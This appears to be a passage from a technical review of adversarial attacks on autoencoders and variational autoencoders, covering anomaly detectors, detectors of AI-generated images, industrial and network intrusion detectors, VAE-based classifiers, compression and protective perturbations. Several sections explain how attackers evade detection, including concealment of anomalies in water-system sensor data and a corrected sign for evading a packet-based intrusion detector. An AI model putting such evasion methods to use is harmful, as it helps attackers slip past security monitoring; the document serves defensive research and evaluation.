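and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold t. For an attacked input, the score is therefore the distance between x + δ and its own reconstruction.

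The threshold is usually a high quantile of the scores on normal data. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which covers networks of connected vehicles, tries percentiles from 90 to 100 and uses the 99th in its other tests. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of normal inputs raise a false alarm. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, that is about ten false alarms for every anomaly, and the 95th percentile would give about 50. The quantile should come from normal data held out from training, because scores on the training data tend to be lower and would set the threshold too low.

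A VAE can also score an input by averaging, over several latent samples, the probability that the decoder assigns to it. *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) proposed this score, where a low value signals an anomaly. If the detector averages log-probabilities and the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the score ranks inputs from most to least anomalous in the same order as their average squared reconstruction error.

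In the two-coordinate example, the mean reconstruction of (s, x₂) is (s + √24·x₂, 0), so the score is √(24x₂² + x₂²) = 5|x₂|. Normal inputs have x₂ = 0 and score zero. With one latent sample instead of the mean, they score 0.1|η|, and the 99th percentile is 0.258, so 0.25 is a realistic threshold.

### False alarms and missed anomalies

With t = 0.25 and the mean reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when an input lies more than 0.05 from the data line. An attacker can cause a false alarm by shifting a normal input just over 0.05 off the line. The attacker has to move an anomaly at (s, 0.2), which scores 1.0, 0.15 towards the line to hide it.

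Whatever the threshold is, the two distances add up to 0.2, which is the anomaly's distance from the line. Raising t to 0.5 makes each distance 0.1. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of failure but increases the other.

Condessa and Kolter call the attack that causes a false alarm an out-of-distribution attack. It starts from normal data and lowers the data's likelihood under the model. A missed anomaly results from an into-distribution attack, which starts from abnormal data and raises its likelihood. They consider into-distribution attacks much harder to defend against, partly because the distribution of all abnormal data is difficult to describe.

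The match is inexact because their definitions use likelihood, while most detectors use reconstruction error. For example, perturbing (1, 0) by (0, 0.08) barely lowers its exact log-likelihood but raises its score from 0 to 0.40, well above the threshold.

If the detector draws one latent sample, an anomaly moved to x₂ = 0.05 passes about half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again. To pass 90% of the time on a single attempt, the anomaly has to move about 0.175 instead of 0.15.

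Averaging 100 samples makes normal scores much less variable, so the 99th percentile of the average squared error is 0.0136, equivalent to a distance of 0.117. An attacker must then move an anomaly 0.188 to give it an even chance of passing, but can give a normal input an even chance of raising a false alarm by moving it only 0.012.

### What a margin at normal inputs covers

Let D be the distance between the clean and perturbed mean reconstructions. The triangle inequality links it to the detector's score:

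D − ‖δ‖ − S(x) ≤ S(x + δ) ≤ D + ‖δ‖ + S(x).

The left side shows why a small r-robustness margin permits false alarms. If a perturbation of length c moves the reconstruction by more than t + c + S(x), the score must exceed t. In the example the worst perturbation moves it by 5c, so a false alarm is possible once 5c > 0.25 + c, or c > 0.0625. The right side rules out false alarms when 5c + c ≤ 0.25, or c ≤ 0.042. The true limit of 0.05 lies between these two bounds.

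For smaller r, the margin is less informative about alarms, because a reconstruction that moves with its input, as it does along the data line, raises no alarm.

These inequalities don't restrict the score of an anomaly. Suppose we replace the encoder's weight of √24 with zero, which makes the model as robust as it can be while still reconstructing points on the line correctly. The score becomes |x₂|, and causing a false alarm now takes a perturbation of 0.25 instead of 0.05. But the anomaly at (s, 0.2) scores only 0.2, so it passes without any attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 restores the original decisions exactly if the detector uses the mean reconstruction, but a detector that draws a single sample would raise an alarm on about 62% of clean normal inputs.

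To prevent missed anomalies, the score has to stay above t throughout the ball around each *anomaly*. If the difference x − g(μ(x)) has Lipschitz constant K, an attacker has to move an anomaly at least

(S(x) − t)/K

to hide it. In the example K = 5, which gives (1.0 − 0.25)/5 = 0.15, the exact distance. The encoder's and decoder's constants give only the upper bound K ≤ 1 + 5 = 6, and so a guaranteed distance of 0.125.

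Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, tried to bring this sensitivity down to 1. Their argument starts from an ideal reconstruction f(x), the point closest to x among all the outputs the autoencoder can produce. For a perturbed input y,

‖y − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖y − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖ + ‖x − f(x)‖.

The first step holds because f(y) is the closest output to y. Swapping x and y gives the reverse bound, so a perturbation of length c can change the score by at most c. The proposed defense, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), approximates f by adjusting the latent code at inference to bring the reconstruction closer to the input. It also rescales each feature's error so that features the model always reconstructs poorly don't dominate the score.

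The guarantee covers the exact projection, which gradient descent on the code may not find. A sensitivity of 1 also isn't an advantage by itself. In the example, exact projection gives the same score, |x₂|, as the encoder with zero weight, so it misses the same anomaly at the old threshold.

Some certificates also apply to detection. If a detector uses the ELBO as its score and raises an alarm for low values, Condessa and Kolter's certified lower bound proves that a normal input can't cause a false alarm at any threshold below that bound. The bound must be for that input, not an average over a test set. Their training doesn't guarantee that anomalies will raise an alarm.

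### Anomalies that pass without an attacker

An autoencoder can also reconstruct an anomaly well with no perturbation at all. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove this for principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the few directions with the greatest variance, and for linear autoencoders trained to their optimum. Let the columns of V be those directions, so the reconstruction of a row vector a is aVVᵀ. If a = kVᵀ for any list of coefficients k, then

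aVVᵀ = kVᵀVVᵀ = kVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large k is, so by choosing k to point outwards from the data, we can find perfectly reconstructed inputs as far as we like from every training example.

The example VAE does the same. It reconstructs (100, 0) exactly, even though s = 100 is 100 standard deviations from the mean of the normal data. The KL term helps only slightly. An encoder and decoder that maximize the ELBO with v = 1/99 return 0.99s for (s, 0), so the error is about 1% of the input's distance from the mean. With a threshold of t = 0.25, an input nearly 25 standard deviations from the mean still passes.

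Bouman and Heskes argue that ReLU networks behave similarly because, far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear. In their two-dimensional experiments, ReLU autoencoders had regions of nearly perfect reconstruction well outside the training data. Autoencoders with sigmoid activations mostly lacked such regions, but one trained on two clusters reconstructed points between them too well.

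They also trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. By decoding codes from a grid, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error of any normal image was 8.47, so every threshold that lets even one normal image through would also pass this anomaly. With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, against a normal minimum of 1.61. (These figures must be sums over pixels, since the mean squared error of such images can't exceed 1.)

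All these models are plain autoencoders. The failures depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one training epoch and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore advise developers to search each trained model for anomalies that it reconstructs with low error. With more than a few latent variables, developers would have to use a gradient search over codes instead of a grid.

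VAEs can also fail on much more ordinary inputs. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) tested a VAE trained on clean images and found that its squared error was almost nine times smaller on strongly blurred images than on clean ones (37.01 versus 27.59 decibels, where higher is better). The detector therefore ranked the blurred images as more normal. The paper attributes this to the VAE's regularization, which favors coarse structure over the fine detail that blurring removes. The plain autoencoder in the same test did not show the reversal.

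Choosing the model with the lowest error on normal data doesn't solve the problem either. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, found that β-VAEs with a more constrained latent space detected anomalies better but reconstructed worse. Detection also varied between random seeds, improving as the distance between the encodings of normal and abnormal data increased.

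### When one class of images is normal

Lo, Oza and Patel's *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) has the most useful test for separating false alarms from missed anomalies. They treated each class of a dataset in turn as normal and the others as anomalous. They attacked normal images to raise their reconstruction error and anomalous images to lower it, with an l∞ budget of 25/255 on MNIST.

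Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed.

On MNIST, the attack lowered the average AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087 for a VAE and from 0.964 to 0.051 for a plain autoencoder. For ARAE, a plain autoencoder from 2020 trained on perturbations that move the latent code, it fell from 0.965 to 0.133. ARAE was designed mainly to improve detection of unperturbed anomalies, and its robustness was tested only by attacking normal images.

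PrincipaLS, a defense proposed by Lo and colleagues, replaces the latent code with a PCA approximation whose components come from normal data. An image's code is a grid of vectors. PrincipaLS first reduces each vector to a multiple of one learned vector, then rebuilds the resulting grid of multiples from eight learned patterns. The decoder then receives mostly what is typical of normal images, so it tends to reconstruct an anomaly as a normal-looking image, which keeps the error high. Lo and colleagues combine PrincipaLS with adversarial training on attacked normal images.

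The next table gives average AUROC for the plain autoencoder, depending on which images the attacker changes.

| Dataset and defense | No attack | Normal images | Anomalies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 0.964 | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.961 | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.357 |
| MNIST, PrincipaLS | 0.973 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 0.892 | 0.284 | 0.788 | 0.088 |
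| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 0.890 | 0.656 | 0.677 | 0.368 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PrincipaLS | 0.909 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.613 |

Adversarial training greatly improves the ranking when the attacker changes normal images but worsens it when the attacker changes anomalies. On MNIST, the figure for changed anomalies falls from 0.939 to 0.753. Judging a detector by its margin at normal inputs would miss this drop, which Lo and colleagues attribute to training only on normal images. PrincipaLS loses less, but on MNIST it also does worse than no defense when only anomalies are changed.

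When both kinds of image were attacked on MNIST, the VAE reached an AUROC of 0.739 with PrincipaLS, compared with 0.521 with adversarial training alone. The attack computed gradients through the defense. Two further attacks added a loss term designed to exploit PrincipaLS directly, but the term made them weaker. A differently designed attack might still work better.

The benefit shrinks quickly when normal data are more varied. With two digits as the normal class, the AUROC under attack was 0.412 with the defense, which is worse than guessing but far above the 0.051 without it. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were barely better than guessing even without an attack, and PrincipaLS reached an AUROC of only about 0.25 under attack.

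APAE did less well on MNIST when the attacker changed both normal and anomalous images, raising the plain autoencoder's AUROC only from 0.051 to 0.104. Goodge and colleagues had attacked only anomalies, using data from an industrial testbed, so the two results concern different threats.

Lo and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack is when it uses the wrong reference point. Against the adversarially trained autoencoder on MNIST, a search that measured error from the clean image left the AUROC at 0.863. Measuring error from the perturbed image, as the detector does, lowered it to 0.357.

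### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images treat a low error as suspicious, unlike most anomaly detectors, because the autoencoder inside an image generator tends to reconstruct that generator's own images more accurately than photographs. In the MNIST tests, raising the error is easier than lowering it. Against these image detectors, raising the error causes a missed detection instead of a false alarm.

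In August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues tested three such detectors. AEROBLADE uses the perceptual distance between an image and its reconstruction. HFI computes the same distance for a blurred copy and subtracts it from the original's, which isolates the error in fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, and its full version adds a score from the generator's diffusion model. Each detector used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, either individually or as an ensemble that takes the lowest of the three errors. The study calls them autoencoders, but Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is a VAE.

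The researchers perturbed 300 generated images, left 100 photographs unchanged, and tried l∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255 with 20 search steps. Detection generally fell to chance or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RDD was slightly more robust than the other methods. The attack that directly raised the perceptual error was stronger than the latent attack, but it changed the images more visibly.

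An attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the detector uses, because perturbations computed for one also worked against the others. Mild JPEG compression weakened the attack a little. Stronger compression did not help, because it made unperturbed images harder to classify too.

The most promising countermeasure is RDD's diffusion score, which the main tests did not include. On 100 images, it became more accurate as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the codes away from those the diffusion model had learned. Adding it helped considerably against the latent attack but much less against the perceptual one. The perturbations were not optimized against this score, so an attacker who optimized against it might remove the benefit. Demchenko and colleagues describe effective defenses as the most pressing open problem.

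They also did not test whether an attacker could make a real photograph look generated by lowering its reconstruction error, which someone might do to discredit genuine evidence.

### Attacks that must obey physics or a protocol

An attacker can change any pixel of an image but has less freedom with industrial sensor data and network packets. There, the attacker can change only the parts they control, and the result must be a possible reading or a valid packet.

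Such limits don't necessarily help much. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked detectors for water distribution systems. Changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors cut the share of anomalies detected from 0.68 to 0.12. For one attack, they didn't use the detector but trained a separate autoencoder to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones. The altered readings also evaded detectors with other architectures. They also ran the attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

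Attackers can also use physical laws to avoid detection. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) constructs false measurements that are consistent with the system's physics, so a detector that looks for inconsistencies detects little. An ordinary autoencoder is poorly suited to this because, even if it reconstructs normal measurements perfectly, a small change to its latent code can produce physically impossible ones. The paper therefore builds physical constraints into the attacker's autoencoder. In the two-coordinate example, the equivalent attack replaces the true value (1, 0) with (3, 0), which leaves the score at zero.

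*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews attacks that search only among physically consistent perturbations and notes that nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law limits the attacker's options. Without that measurement, an operator can't assume that such a law provides much protection.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a plain convolutional autoencoder that treats 235 packets as an image, with one row of bits per packet. The attacker could change only the 32 bits in each row that encode the time since the previous packet. Each of these bits could change by up to half its range, so the attack was restricted by where the changes fell, not by their size.

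The attack shifted the scores of these images, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers wrote the images back as packet files. Packet times have to be whole microseconds and can't run backwards, and rounding undid much of the perturbation. (The attack formula in the paper adds the sign of the error's gradient, which would raise the error. Code for evading the detector should subtract it.)

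Bunzel and Siwakoti then added two detectors for the attack itself. One measures the share of reconstruction error in the timing columns, and it caught 99.7% of attacked images with 2 false positives in 39,058. The other is a small autoencoder for the timing bits alone, and it caught 98.6% of attacked traffic after conversion to packet files.

Neither figure measures how well the system would stop a working attack. The first comes from images that no one had turned back into packets, and the second from packets that had mostly lost their ability to evade the original detector. The attacker also did not know about either addition. The first detector performed below its overall rate on two types of malicious traffic involving one smart light bulb, catching only 28% and 24%.

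### Reporting detection rates under attack

An operator has to choose the threshold t before an attack, so the most informative test is one that fixes t using clean normal data. The results should include the false-alarm rate when the attacker changes normal inputs and the detection rate when the attacker changes anomalies, across a range of perturbation budgets. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) separates the two attacks in this way, although its detector is not an autoencoder and it reports ranking measures such as AUROC, which don't use a fixed threshold.

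The two-coordinate example illustrates a report at a fixed threshold. Suppose the anomalies' distances from the data line are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and the detector uses the mean reconstruction with threshold t = 0.25.

| l2 budget | False alarms, normal inputs attacked | Anomalies detected, anomalies attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 17% |

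Without an attack, this detector has an AUROC of 1 because every anomaly scores above every normal input, yet the detector misses 17% of anomalies at the chosen threshold. AUROC is still useful when there is no natural threshold, as with the detectors of generated images. Estimating it also takes less data than setting a strict threshold, because with only 100 normal inputs, the 99th percentile depends on a single input.

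Each figure should come from the search that finds the lowest score for an anomaly or the highest for a normal input, and that search has to account for any extra detectors. If the score is random, the operator should also report how often an attack succeeds within the number of attempts the system allows.

The developer should state which inputs an attacker can change and test the perturbation as it would arrive, after rounding, compression or conversion to packets. The developer should also report detection rates for each device and type of anomaly alongside the overall rate. Because detection can vary with the random seed, the developer should repeat the test on several trained models, including the one that will be deployed.

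## Systems that rely on a variational autoencoder's encodings

An anomaly detector needs both the input and its reconstruction, but many other systems use only part of a VAE. A classifier may use only the encoding, without running the decoder, and the recipient of a compressed image sees only the reconstruction. The same perturbation can therefore make one of these systems fail without affecting another.

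### When the code and the reconstruction disagree

The same shift in a VAE's code can affect the decoder's output and the output of another system that uses the code by different amounts. Consider a VAE with two latent variables whose decoder multiplies the first by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. A classifier uses only the first variable, and its label depends on whether that variable exceeds 1. For an input with the code (0.5, 0), suppose the perturbation budget lets an attacker raise either the first variable by 0.8 or the second by 0.5. Raising the first variable to 1.3 changes the label but moves the reconstruction by only 0.08. If the attacker raises the second variable instead, the reconstruction moves by 0.5 and the label stays the same.

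Kos and colleagues saw such a disagreement on MNIST with a classifier that read the codes of a VAE-GAN and was 98% accurate on clean images. Their classifier attack always fooled it, but the reconstructions often did not show the target digit. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5.

When a system uses a variational autoencoder's encodings, an evaluation should report how far a perturbation can move them, as well as the reconstruction error. The usual measure is the worst-case Wasserstein-2 distance between the clean and perturbed encodings. Finding this worst case requires an attack that targets the encodings, because the perturbation that changes the reconstruction most may barely change the latent variable that the system uses.

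The raw distance depends on how the encoder scales its latent variables. If an encoder multiplied every latent variable by 10 and the decoder divided by 10, the distance would grow tenfold while every reconstruction stayed the same. Dividing by the typical distance between the clean codes of two different inputs removes this dependence on scale. In the two-coordinate example, a budget of 0.08 moves the code by 0.4, and the codes of two random normal inputs typically lie about 1.4 apart, so the relative shift is 0.28. If the system that will use the codes is already known, researchers should also attack its output directly and report the result.

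### Classifiers that read the code

The ColorMNIST attacks by Kuzina and colleagues showed that an ordinary VAE doesn't protect a classifier that uses its encodings. Two early studies changed the VAE's design to make it a defense.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) gives each class its own region of latent space. The model assigns an input to the class whose center is nearest to its code. It rejects the input if the code lies too far from that center, measured in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), or if the reconstruction error is too high. If an attacker moves the code near the wrong center, the decoder draws the wrong class, which differs from the input and so raises the reconstruction error. This argument depends on the decoder responding strongly to the latent directions that separate the classes,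 unlike the decoder in the example above.

Without an attack, the model labeled 97.97% of MNIST digits correctly, mislabeled 0.22% and rejected the rest. A one-step attack on the encoder never raised the error rate above 3.89%. Ghosh and colleagues also tried an attack that used the decoder and both thresholds. They ran it on 100 images from each class of MNIST and of the house numbers, with every other class as a target. The model either rejected or correctly labeled every attacked image.

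That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from one search that started at zero perturbation and summed several penalties. The printed objective also multiplies by the class covariance, where a Mahalanobis distance requires its inverse. If the code followed the formula, the small latent variances would make the push towards the wrong class almost zero. Rejection by the model is also a success for an attacker who only wants the system to refuse an input.

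*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a classifier with one VAE for each digit. ABS does not use the encoders to classify images, because an attacker can mislead them. Instead, at test time it evaluates 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The label is the digit whose decoder best fits the image.

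This design allows a simple robustness argument. Let e be the distance from the image to the best reconstruction by the correct digit's decoder, and d the distance to the nearest image that any other decoder can produce. A perturbation of length c raises the first distance to at most e + c and lowers the second to no less than d − c. If we ignore the KL terms, the label is safe as long as

c < (d − e)/2.

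With the KL terms included, the average guaranteed l2 radius on MNIST was 0.69. The guarantee holds only if the search finds the true d, because overlooking a closer image would make the radius too large.

The next table gives accuracy under the best of many attacks. The l0 budget limits the number of changed pixels, and "rounded" means the model first turns every pixel fully black or white.

| Model | l2, 1.5 | l∞, 0.3 | l0, 12 pixels |
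|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary classifier, rounded | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training for l∞ | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is clearly the strongest model in l2, but its accuracy under the l∞ attacks is only 8%. Rounding raises this to 77%, but most of that gain probably doesn't come from the VAEs, because rounding alone raises an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the test-time search prevents attacks from computing gradients, which may have given ABS an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by estimating gradients numerically and designing an attack for ABS. ABS is also difficult to scale, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate without any attack.

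### Later tests of the claim

A later comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), copies the ABS figures from the original paper and treats them as upper bounds, so it adds no independent evidence.

Researchers have re-tested a related design. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) introduces VAE-based classifiers that score each class by how well they reconstruct the image and predict the label from its encoding. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 0.01, one of them kept 57.6% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for a standard classifier. But its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 22.6% as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.20. A budget of 0.20 is large enough to defeat almost any image classifier, so the slow decline suggests that the attack had stalled.

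*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score, the label prediction, differed much between classes. An attack on that term alone, averaged over more latent samples, cut accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defense also had a step that rejected unusual predictions. On CIFAR-10, the classifier takes features from another network as input, and perturbing an image so that its features matched those of an image from a different class fooled the classifier and got past the rejection step every time.

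In the same tests, sampling noise made the model mislabel some unperturbed images in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could resubmit such an image until the model mislabeled it.

The 2020 paper's result doesn't show whether its attacks would work on ABS, because ABS has no separate label prediction to attack.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested flow models, which compute exact likelihoods and are not VAEs, and found a similar split between datasets. An attack that had to fool both the classifier and a likelihood-based detector failed on every MNIST image and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. One reason is that the label is a tiny part of what such a model learns. With ten classes, ignoring the label lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, while the image itself accounts for thousands.

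Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect generative classifier can still make confident mistakes that cannot be detected from its likelihood. The inputs that cause these mistakes may occupy a very small region, but in high dimensions many other inputs can lie close to that region. For example, expanding a ball's radius by 10% in 784 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 10³². The theorem shows that such failures are possible, and they occurred in models trained on CIFAR-10. There is therefore reasonable evidence that VAE-based protection works on MNIST, but very little that it works on natural images.

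### Classifiers that read a cleaned reconstruction

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and pass each input through an autoencoder first, hoping that reconstruction removes the perturbation. Kos and colleagues found that classifying the reconstructions of attacked images raised accuracy by 60% on average.

The type of code can matter a great deal. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) compares an ordinary VAE with a vector-quantized one (VQ-VAE) on radio signals. The classifier identifies which of six methods a transmitter used to encode data in a radio wave. The VQ-VAE encodes each signal as 64 vectors and replaces each one with one of 128 learned codewords, which compresses the signal from 65,536 bits to 448.

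In the two-coordinate example, we can imitate this by rounding the code to the nearest whole number. A perturbation of 0.08 moves the code for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.4, which rounds back to 1, so the attack has no effect. A perturbation of 0.12 moves the code to 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the reconstruction moves by a full unit instead of the 0.6 it would move without rounding. Codes near a rounding boundary can be changed by much smaller perturbations. For (1.45, 0), a perturbation just over 0.01 changes the rounded code from 1 to 2. Quantization therefore helps most when clean codes lie close to codewords.

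The radio results at an l∞ budget of 0.1 were:

| System | One-step attack | Projected gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | not stated | about 33% |
| VAE, then classifier | 84% | 54% |
| VQ-VAE, then classifier | over 95% | over 95% |
| Classifier with built-in quantization | over 90% | about 90% |

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe the attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model. But their formulas use only the classifier's gradient and contain no term for the autoencoder in front of it. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on removing perturbations before classification, calls this kind of attack gray-box, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but not the cleaning step. The 54% and 95% figures therefore measure how well each autoencoder removes a perturbation designed against the classifier alone, not how well it would resist an attacker who targeted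 the whole system.

Defenses that clean input images can fail when the attack accounts for the cleaning step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defense that cleaned images with a Fourier-type transform. Once the attack included the transform, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 without a defense. *FlowPure* (2025) tests cleaning methods based on flow and diffusion models. Against attackers with full gradient access, accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, and the paper concludes that none of the methods was practical.

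Choosing a codeword has no useful gradient, but an attacker can substitute an approximate one. The classifier with built-in quantization is a closer test because the attack targets that model. But the paper doesn't explain how the attack's gradient passes through the random choice of codeword, so the 90% may be partly due to a weak search for perturbations.

Other conditions limit the result. The signals had little background noise, and the attacker altered stored or transferred data instead of transmitting over the air. The researchers chose the number and length of codewords that worked best for the VQ-VAE. They demonstrated a large advantage for discrete codes against a fixed attack on one classifier.

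They also propose a latent measure for discrete codes. It counts the codewords that appear only after the attack and divides by the number that change between two random encodings of the same clean signal. The division accounts for changes that random quantization causes even without an attack, but it also makes a noisier encoder look better, so results should include the undivided count too. The measure ignores where in the sequence each codeword occurs, so an attack that only rearranged them would score zero. Results should therefore also include the number of changed positions.

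### Compression and transmission

When a VAE is used for compression, the reconstruction itself does the harm. Kos and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who share a VAE and save bandwidth by exchanging only encodings. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's encoding into a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The sender and receiver can also be the same person, who stores compressed images and opens them later.

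The experiments demonstrate a more modest version of this, turning digits into other digits and faces into other faces. In one set of 12 house numbers, 11 were reconstructed as the target digit, though two of the altered inputs already looked like that digit to a person. The payment request is hypothetical, and so is an attack that deceives a surveillance system that compresses video before analyzing it. Kos and colleagues did not attack the neural compression schemes that existed at the time.

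A sender who has the decoder can check for this attack by decoding the exact code before transmitting it. This produces the same reconstruction the receiver will get, because the random draw has already happened. If the sender transmits only when the reconstruction is within a distance t of the input, the receiver's error cannot exceed t, even for a perturbed input. The check takes one decoder pass per image and has the same weaknesses as the chosen distance.

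### Changing the code directly

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, studied an attacker who alters the code before it reaches the decoder. The encoder's robustness makes no difference to this attack, and the attacker can choose codes that no real input would produce. The attacker needs access to the channel or to stored codes, whereas an input attack only requires supplying an image. In the two-coordinate example, changing the code by 0.1 moves the reconstruction by 0.1, while changing the input by 0.1 moves it by 0.5.

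If the code is sent as exact bits, the receiver can use standard message authentication to detect any alteration. This does not protect against a perturbed input, because the input is changed before encoding and the resulting code arrives unaltered.

Lu and Chen attacked models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Reconstructions got worse on all three, and with the largest MNIST budget, 1, the attack turned digits almost entirely black. That budget may not be small. The paper defines it as a Euclidean length, but the update rule moves every latent variable by the same amount and then clips it, as is usual for an l∞ budget. With ten latent variables, an l∞ budget of 1 allows a change of Euclidean length up to √10 ≈ 3.2, about the length of a typical code drawn from the prior. The default step size was also 1, at least as large as every MNIST budget, so the search was coarse.

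They conclude that autoencoders with fixed codes are more robust than VAEs to these attacks. On MNIST, the robustness scores of the fixed-code models were 11% to 14% higher, but on CelebA the difference was about 1% or less. They also found that raising the total-correlation penalty of a β-TCVAE from 1 to 50 lowered its latent robustness by 12% to 14% on two perceptual measures, although Willetts and colleagues had found that a larger penalty often helped against perturbed inputs. A developer should therefore test the attack that targets the exposed part of the system.

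Training the decoder on attacked codes helped against changes similar in size to those used in training, but under much larger changes it did worse than ordinary training on one of the two measures. All these experiments manipulated codes in software, so harm to a working communication system remains a conjecture.

### Image generators and protective perturbations

Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, edit an image by encoding it with a VAE, changing the code with a diffusion model and decoding the result. An image's owner can add a perturbation to disrupt this editing. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) proposed PhotoGuard, which "immunizes" photographs with such perturbations so that attempts to manipulate them produce unrealistic pictures. Artists' tools use similar perturbations to hinder the copying of a style.

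One version of PhotoGuard searches for a perturbation that makes the whole editing process return a chosen image, such as a black one. *MIRAGE* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of computation because the search has to compute gradients through the entire diffusion model. Attacking only the VAE's encoder takes much less. *DCT-Shield* (2025) lists several variants: PhotoGuard's encoder attack moves the code towards that of a blank image, EditShield moves it as far as possible from the original image's code, and AdvDM and Mist combine an encoder attack with one on the diffusion model.

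These studies show that a perturbation can spoil edits made with the model it targets. But an image's owner has to choose the perturbation before publishing, and anyone who later downloads the image can try one countermeasure after another. A robust encoder, though normally desirable, would also weaken the protection.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) warns that cleaning an image can remove its protection. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests two cleaning methods that use only public models and data. One replaces the VAE's encoder and keeps its decoder, and the other rebuilds the image with a different kind of generator. Protections carried over poorly to editing models other than the one they targeted, and little protection remained after cleaning. *MIRAGE* also reports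 that existing methods fail on some newer editing models.

Developers have responded with protective perturbations that are harder to remove. Yang and colleagues designed AntiPure to survive common cleaning methods. When generators were fine-tuned on cleaned images, AntiPure distorted their output more than other protections did. Larger perturbations can survive JPEG compression better, but they leave visible noise in the picture, according to *DCT-Shield*.

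*BlurGuard* (2025) uses the most suitable test. It allows an l∞ budget of 16/255, applies seven cleaning methods to each protected image, from JPEG compression to diffusion-based cleaning, and keeps the result in which the protection performed worst. The test covers only known methods, so a photograph published today may not resist image editors released later. Salman and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and argued that the companies that build image generators should provide and support immunization, because individual users can't keep it effective on their own.

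### Agents that see through a VAE

World Models and DARLA both describe agents that learn by trial and error and use a VAE to encode camera images. World Models also feeds the codes to a network that retains information from earlier frames, so one bad code could affect later decisions. The classifier results make it plausible that perturbed images would harm these agents, but they do not establish it, because an agent's actions change what it sees next, which may correct a small error or make it worse. A test should perturb frames while the agent is running and measure the loss in task performance, along with crashes or other dangerous outcomes. The latent distance would help explain a failure, but a large shift in the code does no harm if the agent still chooses a good action.
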